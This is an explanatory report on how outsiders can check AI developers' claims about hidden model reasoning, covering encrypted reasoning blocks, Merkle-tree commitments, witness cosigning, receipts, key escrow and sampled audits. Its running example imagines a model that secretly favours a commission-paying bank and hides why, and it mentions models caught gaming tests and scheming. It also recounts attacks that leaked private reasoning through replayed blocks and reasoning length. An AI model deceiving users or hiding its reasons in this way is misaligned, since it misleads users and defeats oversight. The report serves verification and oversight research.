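# How outsiders can verify an AI system's private reasoning

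## What is hidden, and what outsiders want to know

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most large developers hide this reasoning from users, regulators and rival firms, but still make claims about it. They say that it is honest, that it was produced by the model the customer paid for, and that it led to the published answer. Outsiders who cannot read the reasoning cannot test these claims directly. The methods for getting evidence without full disclosure come from cryptography, auditing, betting and computer chip design.

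In this report, private reasoning means the reasoning that an AI system does before it answers and that its developer does not show to outsiders. The chain of thought is the part of this reasoning that the model writes as text. A reasoning record is the stored chain of thought from one run, together with the prompt, the answer and any calls the model made to outside tools such as a search engine.

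### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model that has to answer at once cannot write down intermediate results. According to the essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised scores on mathematics tests by as much as 340%. OpenAI then trained a model, o1, to work step by step, and introduced it in September 2024.

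The model writes its chain of thought and then its answer in one stream of text. *What is reasoning*, an essay of August 2026, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. One marker in the stream opens an "analysis" channel, another opens a "final" channel, and ordinary software sends the contents of each to a different place. So the decision to hide a chain of thought concerns the software around the model, and the model writes the text either way.

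*Thinking Mode*, a guide for programmers from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs tomorrow's date and calls a tool that returns the current date, April 19, 2026. It then writes that tomorrow must be April 20 and calls a weather tool with that date. It writes the answer only after the forecast comes back, and includes a suggestion to bring a light jacket.

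OpenAI says its models' chains of thought range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard model designs cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so a reader of the text may catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Whether the text shows what determined an answer is a separate and contested question.

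### What each developer shows

As of autumn 2026, DeepSeek's V4 models, unlike those of its large competitors, return the chain of thought itself, in a field beside the answer.

OpenAI does not return the raw chain of thought from models it hosts. A customer can request a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first require the customer's organisation to verify itself. For gpt-oss, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to other firms how to pass the raw text on to their users. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

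Anthropic now discloses less of its models' reasoning than it used to. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking. The Claude 4 models returned a summary instead, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* referred customers to the sales team in the rare cases where they needed the original. According to the current guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and recent models leave the thinking field empty by default. Customers who ask for a summary get one written by a different model. On several of these models, the service may also refuse a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer.

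By default, Google returns only the answer. Customers can switch on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and the edition that covers Gemini 3.6 Flash also describes only summaries. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, offers summaries for Grok 4.7, according to its *Reasoning*, last updated on November 23, 2026.

Meta's practice is less clear. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), which introduced the company's model to programmers, describes a coding tool that displays reasoning in a dimmed block, but doesn't specify whether the user sees the original or a summary. *Meta Model API*, a guide to the third-party software library ReqLLM, describes an option for summaries and another for encrypted reasoning, which suggests that Meta follows much the same pattern as OpenAI.

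A summary is weak evidence about the hidden reasoning it describes. The developer controls the program that writes the summary, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have no tools for comparing the summary with the original. Customers still pay for all the hidden tokens, which has led to disputes.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a customer reports looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, keeps on his disk. He found a 600-character string instead of readable text. The string was an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and Anthropic holds the key.

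OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI return similar blocks. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* and explained why they exist. Many customers' programs use a connection that keeps no memory between requests, often because the customer has asked the provider to store nothing. These programs resend the whole conversation with each request. A model that has paused to call a tool needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes, so the provider gives the customer's program an encrypted copy. The program returns the copy unchanged with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it so the model can continue.

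Green found that the blocks grow when the model reasons for longer and that the server rejects them if the encrypted data is changed at all. Both facts suggest authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key to scramble text and detect tampering. This protects the provider, which can confirm that the block came from its own server and that the customer has not edited it.

The customer gets no comparable assurance. Anthropic calls the field a "signature", but Green's tests found no digital signature in it. Anyone can check a digital signature with the signer's public key, whereas only the holder of the secret key can check one of these blocks, and that key would also let the provider make a new valid block at any time. If a customer keeps a block and later asks what it contains, the provider can decrypt it and read out some text, but the customer cannot tell whether that text is the full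 chain of thought, an edited version or an invention. If the cipher is GCM or ChaCha, as Green thought likely, a party that chooses its keys for the purpose can also, with the usual forms of either, construct one block that decrypts to two different texts. Even an honest decryption would not show which model wrote the words.

In May 2026 a block produced in one account could also be used in another, which the providers may not have intended. Green took a block from a session in which a model had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a session on a different account, where the model produced the same number unprompted. He inferred that each provider probably used one key for all its customers. The providers now describe tighter rules, though these give customers nothing to check. OpenAI discards blocks that a customer moves to another organisation and, from GPT-6.2 onwards,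 blocks whose preceding conversation has changed. Anthropic applies a similar check of the conversation on its newest models, and blocks from some of these models work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it.

A customer can observe the size of a block of hidden reasoning. Green gave a model a secret one-byte value and told it never to reveal it. The model was then asked to do an easy calculation if a given bit was 0 and a long checksum if it was 1, with identical visible output in both cases. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit, the length of the hidden reasoning revealed the bits, and the response time gave a very similar signal. Private reasoning can therefore leak through its length, though length is of little use in judging whether the reasoning was honest.

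### Why developers keep the text private

The commercial reason for hiding reasoning is to prevent copying. A rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation, and worked reasoning makes better training material than answers alone. OpenAI describes its removal of transplanted blocks as one of its safeguards against distillation, while Anthropic justifies summaries more loosely as "preventing misuse". The concern is real, but it is a weaker objection to a limited inspection. Distillation takes many examples, so a few hundred records given to an auditor would probably be of little use to a competitor.

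Some of the text may be unfit to show. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning. A developer that doesn't moderate the chain of thought must expect it to contain material the model would leave out of an answer, such as the dangerous part of a request it then declines. Anthropic puts passages it redacts for safety in a separate kind of encrypted block.

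The reason for hiding chains of thought that matters most for verification is to avoid pressure to make them look good. Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI argued in September 2024 that a hidden chain of thought was a unique opportunity for such monitoring. If the public could read them too, developers would be tempted to train away embarrassing passages. The model might then learn to leave a bad intention out of the text while still acting on it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure because it wants developers to face no outside pressure to "sanitize" the text.

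That argument is stronger against publishing the reasoning than against letting an auditor inspect it. An auditor who reads it in confidence and reports a number puts far less pressure on the developer to change the wording than members of the public sharing screenshots would. Some pressure remains, because a developer that fears a bad number has a motive to train the model until its reasoning reads well. The argument also suits firms that would want secrecy anyway.

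Users' privacy is a reason to hide reasoning from third parties. The developers' guides do not give it as a reason to hide the text from the customer, which would make little sense because the customer supplied the prompt. Reasoning records contain whatever people type into a prompt or attach to it, including medical questions and company files, and such details pass readily into the chain of thought, as Green's social security number did. An outside check therefore has to protect users as well as the developer.

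### Why outsiders want evidence

An early OpenAI report on verifiable claims in AI development described what outsiders may want to check. A user may want to confirm a privacy promise before sharing sensitive documents. A regulator may need to trace the steps that led to an accident, and a developer may want to know that its competitors are not cutting corners. The report listed ten mechanisms that could help, including third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware. It was published years before reasoning models produced written deliberation that outsiders could ask about.

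Reasoning models make each of these questions more pressing. Lawyers, doctors and programmers now act on answers without being able to inspect the reasoning behind them, though the developer can. The Frontier Model Forum reports that monitoring chains of thought has already caught models gaming their tests and scheming. A developer that monitors its records therefore knows something about how often its models plan to deceive, while outsiders know only what the developer chooses to announce. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graded access, with full text for firms that use models in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators can audit. This would help, but recipients would still need some assurance that the text is genuine and complete.

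### One claim that contains five

A hypothetical developer logs 1,000,000 private deliberations a month and claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contains a plan to mislead the user. If the claim is true, at most 99 of the month's records contain such a plan. Even if the developer handed over every record, reading them all would take 100,000 hours, which is a year's work for fifty people. This assumes an average chain of thought of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

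The developer's sentence rests on five separate claims, and some can be true while others are false. Suppose the model advises people on savings accounts and one bank pays the developer a commission. In 450 deliberations, the model notes the commission, chooses that bank's account and decides not to mention why. The true rate is 4.5 in 10,000, but the developer announces 60 cases, which is well under its limit.

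The integrity claim is that nobody has altered a record since it was made. It can be true even if the completeness claim, that no record has been left out, is false. If the developer deletes 390 of the 450 incriminating records and leaves the rest unchanged, every record an auditor opens will be authentic, but the auditor will find only 60 incriminating ones.

The provenance claim is that the named model produced the record and that the record led to the published answer. That claim can be false even when the records are complete. This time the developer files one record for every answer it sent, but in the 390 awkward cases it files a chain of thought that a tamer model wrote for the same prompt. Every answer has a record, and no record has changed since the developer filed it, but the text in 390 of them played no part in the advice.

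Even when provenance is secure, the content claim may be wrong. A content claim is about what the records contain, in this case how many include a plan to mislead. The developer keeps all 1,000,000 genuine records and counts the plans with a grader, which is a person or program that reads a record and gives a verdict. This grader is a program that looks for words like "deceive". It misses 390 records in which the model wrote that it would "keep the focus on the welcome bonus".

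Lastly, the content claim can be true and the faithfulness claim false. The faithfulness claim is that the written record shows the reasoning that decided the answer. Suppose the model writes an explicit plan in only 60 deliberations, so that even the most careful reader would agree with the developer's count. In another 390, the commission tips the model towards the same account, while the chain of thought covers only branch opening hours. Provenance holds in those runs because the model wrote the text and then gave the answer, but the text omits the commission's influence.

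The developer publishes the same number in all four versions of the story. To tell the versions apart, an outsider needs different evidence for each claim. The order also matters, because even a flawless reading of the records is worth little if the developer chose which ones to keep.

### Terms from cryptography and hardware

A hash is a short value that a public procedure computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common procedure, always yields 256 bits, and changing a single comma in the input produces an unrelated result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

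A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner can reveal the data later but cannot change it. In the simplest version, the developer hashes a record together with a long random string and publishes the hash. When the developer later reveals the record and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. An encrypted reasoning block does not give this assurance. The random string prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the record against the published hash.

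A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to many records at once. The developer hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds for 1,000,000 records. The developer can later prove that a record belongs under the root by revealing that record and 20 other hashes, without revealing any other records.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In principle, the developer could use one to prove that a stated grading program, run over the records under a published root, flags fewer than 100 of them. Such a proof is sound if a false statement passes the check only with a stated small probability.

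A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's operator. It can sign a statement of what it ran, called an attestation, with keys that trace back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider who accepts the attestation has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security instead of the developer's account of what ran.

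## Commitments to reasoning records

With a Merkle tree, a developer can commit to a month's 1,000,000 records in one 32-byte root and open any of them later. This addresses the integrity claim with little computation. It does much less to support the completeness claim, and it doesn't oblige the developer to open a record it wants to keep private.

### How a developer commits to a record and opens it

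When a run ends, the developer's server writes the prompt, chain of thought, tool calls and answer into one string of bytes. The same record must always produce the same bytes, or an honest developer will fail its own check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a logging system for AI agents, uses a strict binary format because JSON, a common text format, allows several ways to write the same number or order the same fields.

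The server then draws a random 256-bit string, called a salt, and hashes it together with the record. The resulting hash is a leaf, one of the hashes in the bottom row of the Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, requires the log to put a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, a developer could present two hashes from inside the tree as if they were a record.

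Every hour the developer computes the root of the tree so far, signs it together with the time and the number of leaves, and publishes it. This produces 720 roots in a 30-day month, with about 1,400 new records added between consecutive roots.

Laurie and colleagues give an example of an opening in a tree of seven entries. To open the fourth entry, the log supplies the hash of the third entry, the hash that covers the first two, and the hash that covers the last three. The checker hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the published root. In the running example, an opening takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the record and its salt. Proofs stay short for much larger logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

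Opening a record also gives the auditor a hash of the neighbouring record, and the salt keeps the auditor from using that hash to work out the neighbour's contents. Suppose the auditor can guess everything in the neighbouring record except a nine-digit social security number. Without a salt, a graphics processor could hash all billion possible versions of the record in minutes and find the one that matches. With a secret 256-bit salt in the record, the auditor would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. Each record needs its own salt because opening a record reveals its salt. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, rejected plain hashes of email addresses because they could be guessed in the same way when he built a public directory of encryption keys.

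The developer has to preserve the salts as carefully as the records. Valsorda points out that an operator who has lost the original data is indistinguishable from one who refuses to reveal it. The path of hashes is easier to protect. *MemMark* (2026), a scheme for checking AI agents' memories, stores the path beside each record when it seals the log, so an auditor can check a surviving record even if the operator has lost the rest.

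All of this takes little computing. Using an ordinary computer and mostly synthetic data, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of log per event. At that rate, a month of the example would take 48 seconds of computing and half a gigabyte of storage. Long chains of thought take longer to hash and need far more space, but the computing would still take only minutes a month.

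### Showing everyone the same history

A published root is of little use if different people see different roots. The developer in the savings-account example could keep two trees, one with all 450 incriminating records and one with only 60 of them, and give the regulator the root of the second. Every opening from that tree would verify against that root. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) treats this, known as a split view or equivocation, as the most significant attack a log's operator can mount.

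Certificate Transparency deals with a similar problem on the web. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has vouched for it, but an authority can vouch for an impostor by mistake or under pressure. Authorities therefore enter their certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never ordered. The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection.

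The operator shows that it has only added entries by supplying a consistency proof, a short list of hashes from which anyone can compute both an old root and a new one. In the seven-entry tree, four hashes link the root after three entries to the root after seven. For a log of 1,000,000 reasoning records, the proof would need at most 21 hashes.

A consistency proof connects two roots that the same person holds, but doesn't show that other people received the same roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show its clients inconsistent views, and say that clients must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Newer logs reduce this trust by using witnesses, which are independent organisations that countersign roots without seeing any reasoning records. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs the next one only if it receives a valid consistency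 proof between the two.

Suppose the developer names ten witnesses and outsiders accept a root only with seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, and three corrupt witnesses would not be enough. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) applies the same ratio to more than 3,000 witnesses, of whom 1,000 could collude without being able to rewrite history. The witnesses have to be independent of the developer and of each other. The 2017 paper on software distribution argues that a second log would add little protection because the same group would have run both.

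Outsiders should also check the date on a root, using the timestamps on witness signatures. Valsorda found that his first version lacked this check, so the server could have hidden recent entries by handing out an old root.

If the developer and its critics can't agree on witnesses, the developer can write its roots to a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum. The same roots would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those prices, the 720 hourly roots in the example would cost about $1.65 or $4,960 a month. When the researchers tampered with a test log of 10,000 events, the version with Merkle roots revealed every edit, deletion and reordering, but only the version that also published its roots revealed a forked history.

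Timestamping services are another option. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, notes that seals and timestamps from approved providers carry a legal presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services.

### What published hashes might leak

Developers may worry that even hashes would reveal information about their operations. In an online discussion of whether AI companies should publish hashes of their agents' runs, one participant objected that the number of hashes would show how much AI labour a company was using and how this changed over time. Fewer hashes at night or at weekends might also show how much the agents depended on human staff.

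Another participant replied that the company could hide the true number by adding hashes of random strings. A better option, they said, was to publish one short commitment to the whole hidden log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. To disclose an incident later, the company would reveal the relevant entry with a zero-knowledge proof that it belonged to the log and that entries had only been added, never changed or removed. The sceptic accepted that this would probably hide the signal, but still thought it safer to publish less.

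A fixed schedule is a good answer to the worry about volume, provided the company also withholds the number of entries, which Certificate Transparency logs publish with every root. The proposal needs zero-knowledge proofs because ordinary openings would also reveal the log's approximate size. For example, a path of 20 hashes implies more than 524,288 entries.

The 50-millisecond interval seems excessive for the running example, where it would produce about 52 million commitments a month for 1,000,000 records. A shorter interval leaves less time to rewrite a record before the next root fixes it, and an hour is long enough for a program to find and replace embarrassing text. But no interval is short enough to prevent a dishonest developer from changing the text before hashing it.

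The sceptic's other worry was that certain hash functions might one day be broken, which would make years of published hashes a valuable target for anyone trying to recover the private reasoning. This objection seems weaker. A 32-byte hash can't contain a 1,500-word chain of thought, and if the salt is longer than the hash, almost any guess at the text will match for some value of the salt, so a match wouldn't confirm the guess. The greater danger is that a broken hash function might let the developer find a second record that matches an old hash and substitute it for the original. The developer can guard against this by committing to the whole log again with a stronger function before the old one is broken.

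### What a commitment cannot show

A hash commits the developer to whatever record its software produces, even if that record is false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually keeps the record of the run. They made one harness leave the model's reply out of 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others as it wrote them. All 28 records passed verification by the harness's own hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one.

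Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues also altered 115 records and mixed them with the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. An AI examiner based on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

Leaving a run out altogether is easier still. Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two cases. In the first, an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the second, the agent also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. An auditor who has only the log sees the same two entries in both cases, so no sound rule lets the auditor conclude that every email had permission. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because the missing email changes none of them.

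*Mandato* makes a stronger claim for its design, that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator. This holds for an entry the operator deletes after publishing a root, but it can't hold for an event that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and say their system does not try to guarantee completeness. They also leave the chain of thought out of their records, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. That restriction would not apply to a provider that logs its own model's reasoning.

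Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply in which the model calls several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this or a similar fault had removed tool calls from the records of 19 of 28 GPT-5.5 runs. The remaining entries looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

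If outsiders obtain 100 genuine records, out of the month's 1,000,000, that contain a plan to mislead, they have refuted the developer's claim even if other records are missing. But a clean log supports the claim only if they also have reason to believe that the developer logged every run.

### Finding missing records

The simplest remedy is to number every request as it arrives and put the number in the record. If the developer later deletes record 48,213, there will be a gap in the numbers. However, a developer that removes records before numbering the rest will leave no gap, so the numbers are useful only once somebody else has a copy.

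The user can hold that copy. The developer would send each answer with a signed receipt containing the request's number and the hash of its record. The user's program would later fetch the path from that hash to a published root. Certificate Transparency works similarly. A log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and if the log can't later prove that it contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the log.

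A small share of users could protect everyone by checking their receipts against the log. Suppose the developer gives a receipt for every answer but leaves 390 incriminating records out of the log. If 1% of users check their receipts, and the developer can't tell which ones, the chance that none of the 390 is checked is 0.99^390, or about 2%. If only 0.1% check, that chance rises to about 68%. The checking therefore has to be automatic, since few people will do it by hand.

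The developer could also withhold the receipt. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for reasoning records, requires a system to write a record before it makes any lasting change. It would help if the server likewise released no answer until the record was in the log. Outsiders can't see whether the server follows this rule, but the user's program can refuse any answer that comes without a valid receipt. The designers of Certificate Transparency hoped browsers would eventually enforce logging in the same way, by rejecting certificates that no log contained.

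If the developer hashes the prompt, the reasoning and the answer separately before combining the hashes into a receipt, the user can check the prompt and answer without seeing the reasoning. But the developer could still log an invented chain of thought between them. Receipts make it hard to omit a run that had an outside user, so a dishonest developer is more likely to substitute fake reasoning, which is a problem of provenance.

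Another approach is to have a second party keep its own log. Dai and colleagues placed such a log between the harness and the model and compared it with the harness's record. Entries found only in the outside log counted as omissions, and entries found only in the record counted as inventions or rewrites. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for inventions and rewrites flagged none of 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log byte for byte, so whoever ran the sandbox could not have altered that log unnoticed.

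Outsiders can't copy that arrangement directly when the model provider is under suspicion, because the provider's copies are then the developer's own records. A customer or a network operator can log the prompt, the answer and perhaps an encrypted block of reasoning. Those logs show that a run took place but not what the model wrote in private.

Many runs, such as those of agents working inside the company, have no outside user. They still use chips and electricity, so an inspector could compare the computation recorded in the log with meter readings. At 2,000 tokens each, 1,000,000 chains of thought come to 2 billion tokens, and the 390 missing records would account for 780,000 of them, or 0.039%. A chip or power meter is unlikely to detect so small a difference, though it could reveal a large project that the developer had kept out of the log. Customers' bills are more precise because they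 can show the number of hidden tokens in each request, but the developer produces both the bills and the log.

### Making the developer open its records

Even a complete log is of little use to outsiders if the developer can refuse to open it. One safeguard is to publish the rules for opening the log before the records exist. Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim is checkable only if it specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and if the decision rule is fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. For the running example, the rules might cover every answer the named model sent to customers in a given month, specify the version of the grading rubric, and require that records be chosen at random.

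The rules also have to cover cases where the developer cannot open a record. Zhao and colleagues would call such a case undecidable and report the loss separately, because a missing record does not prove misconduct. This is fair to a company whose disk has failed, but it gives a dishonest company a reason to lose its worst records. A stricter rule would count each unopened record as a plan to mislead, so a developer that admitted to 60 such plans and could not produce another 40 records would reach 100 and fail. The stricter rule seems better here because a developer that knows it in advance can keep backups.

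A contract can turn the rules into a duty that someone else can enforce. A large customer or an insurer might insist on a deadline for each opening and a fixed penalty for missing it, since the harm caused by an unopened record would be hard to prove. But the parties can also agree to change the contract, and the public might never hear about the change.

Key escrow relies less on the developer's continued cooperation. The developer encrypts its records, stores the encrypted files with an outside party, and divides the decryption key among trustees. In the standard method, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the developer hides the key *s* in a random curve, *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², and gives each of five trustees one point on it. The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Any three points determine the curve and so the key, but two points leave every possible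 key equally likely. If each trustee independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, at least three will be available 99.1% of the time. If each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough are corrupt to read the files in secret is about 0.1%.

If a single key covered every record, the trustees would have to expose a month of users' conversations to open one. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a scheme in which a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and each batch key generates a key for each event in the batch. An auditor with the keys to three events can't work out any others, but anyone who obtains a batch key can read the whole batch. The researchers therefore promise selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates. If each batch covered an hour and the trustees held shares of the batch keys, they would have to unlock about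 1,400 records to hand over one, so they would need strict privacy rules of their own.

The trustees must also make sure the files are real, because a developer could deposit random bytes. They could decrypt a few records from time to time, hash each with its salt, and check the result against the published root.

Without a contract or escrow, the rules for opening are a promise that the developer can withdraw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge when it took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic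 argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on.

That argument may well be right, but it applied just as much when the company made the pledge. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a model of two firms whose race could end in a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. On this account, it is especially hard for a firm to keep a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and a promise to stop when they stop depends on the firm being able to check that they have.

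A company can also disappoint people without withdrawing a promise. Critics accused OpenAI of withholding computing power the company had pledged to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. They conceded that, read literally, the pledge might not require OpenAI to provide any until 2027. Rules for opening records therefore need dates and numbers.

Opening a few hundred records is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so developers should find it easier to keep a promise to do so. They will be most tempted to break it in a month when the records look bad. Under escrow, a developer that changed its mind could stop depositing new records, but outsiders would notice, and it could not take back the roots it had published or the keys its trustees already held.

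## Sampled audits

People can't read a log of 1,000,000 records, so an auditor reads a random sample and estimates how often plans to mislead occur in the rest. This tests the content claim, but it works only if the log is complete, its records are genuine, and the developer can't predict or influence which records the auditor will open.

### The order of the steps

At the end of the month, the developer publishes the final root of its Merkle tree, the number of records under it and the rubric the auditor will use. A random value, the challenge seed, is released only after that. Anyone can hash the seed together with each record's number and read the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. A record is sampled if its fraction is below 0.03, which selects about 30,000 records. The developer reveals the sampled records and proves that they match the root, and the auditor reads them and publishes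 the number of plans found.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a network in which strangers run AI models for one another, uses a similar rule to choose which jobs to check. Because anyone can recompute the selection, the operator can't secretly audit less than it promised or pick whom to audit.

A developer that knew the seed before it published the root could cheat with little effort. In the savings-account example, about 14 of the 450 incriminating records would fall in the sample, and the developer would need to rewrite only those to pass the audit.

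Computing the seed from the root means nobody has to supply it, but it also lets the developer search for a favourable sample. Changing one record's salt changes the root and therefore the sample. The chance that a 3% sample misses all 450 records is 0.97^450, or about 1 in 900,000. At 10,000 attempts a second, a program would take about a minute and a half on average to find a root whose sample misses them all. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured the same attack on a system that checks randomly chosen pieces of a model's computation. In one setting, a fair draw would have caught the cheating 65% of the time, but the attacking program needed only three attempts on average to escape, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

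An outside seed doesn't help if the developer can register several roots and choose among them afterwards, or choose which day's random value counts. Lim and Yong therefore require an independent service to record exactly one commitment for each audit before the seed exists, and they don't allow a new draw when an audit is retried. In the running example, the witnesses who countersign the roots could record the commitment.

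The rubric has to be public before the seed for a similar reason. If the developer and the auditor could decide what counts as "a plan to mislead" after seeing the sample, they could choose a definition that excludes the awkward cases.

The auditor must also publish the result, whatever it is. An audit of 3,000 records from a log with 450 plans finds none of them about 26% of the time. A developer that commissioned such audits privately would need about four, on average, to get one that found nothing and could be announced. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which reviewed how AI developers report test results, notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that the event never occurred. Even with a count, readers need to know the sampling rule, the behaviour the test looked for and the error it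 allowed.

### Where the seed comes from

The auditor can supply a random number. This satisfies the auditor, but everyone else has to trust that the developer didn't get it early. A public randomness beacon requires less trust. The US standards agency NIST publishes a new random value every minute, and a group of organisations jointly runs another beacon, drand, so that no single member can predict or choose its output. The rules would specify in advance which value to use, such as the first one published after noon on the second day of the next month.

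*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing the training of AI models, allows the seed to come from either a beacon or the hash of a blockchain block, provided the value becomes available only after the commitments. A block hash is somewhat weaker because whoever produces the block can discard it and forgo the reward if they don't like the hash. An auditor who distrusts every public source can commit to a secret number before the developer publishes its root, reveal it after the beacon's round, and hash the two values together. The developer would then have to corrupt both the beacon and the auditor to know the seed in advance.

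### How many records to read

If a share *p* of the records contains a plan to mislead, one random record is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent draws are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one record with such a plan is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of producing at least one finding if the log has that rate. Solving 0.9999^*n* = 0.05 gives a sample size of *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, auditors can estimate *n* as 3/*p* for any small rate *p*. The 95% is the chance that the test would catch a log at the limit, not the chance that the developer is telling the truth, which also depends on what else the auditor knows.

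The formula allows the same record to be drawn twice, so an auditor who never repeats a record does slightly better. With *K* bad records among *N*, the exact detection probability is 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced model training, gives this exact formula, provided that the bad records were fixed before anyone drew the randomness. For 100 plans in 1,000,000 records, sampling without repeats reduces the sample to about 29,500.

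An honest developer will often fail a test that allows no findings. If the log contains 60 plans, as the developer says, the log will pass only 16% of the time with a sample of 30,000 records. The auditor can allow some findings by reading more records. With a sample of 250,000 and a limit of 17 findings, a log with 100 plans would pass less than 5% of the time, and a log with 60 would pass a little over three-quarters of the time. A developer that wants the auditor to read fewer records should therefore claim a maximum rate well above its true rate.

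Readers also miss some bad records. If a reader catches a share *s* of them, the detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. At *s* = 0.8, the required sample with no findings grows from about 30,000 records to about 37,400. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for a much looser limit of 5%. It gives about 75 transcripts for people who catch 80% of flaws and about 120 for AI graders that catch half.

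Those were planning assumptions. In tests against human verdicts, graders built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% to 93% of flaws, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The graders were looking for defects in AI tests, such as answers left where the model being tested could find them, so these rates may not apply to deception. If they did, the worst of these graders would need about 176,000 records.

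A larger sample compensates only for random misses. The keyword-searching grader in the savings-account example would overlook the same kind of plan no matter how many records it read.

### What the reading costs

Reading 30,000 records at six minutes each takes 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. The larger sample needed when the reader catches only 80% of problem records takes 3,740 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the two samples would cost $150,000 and $187,000 a month.

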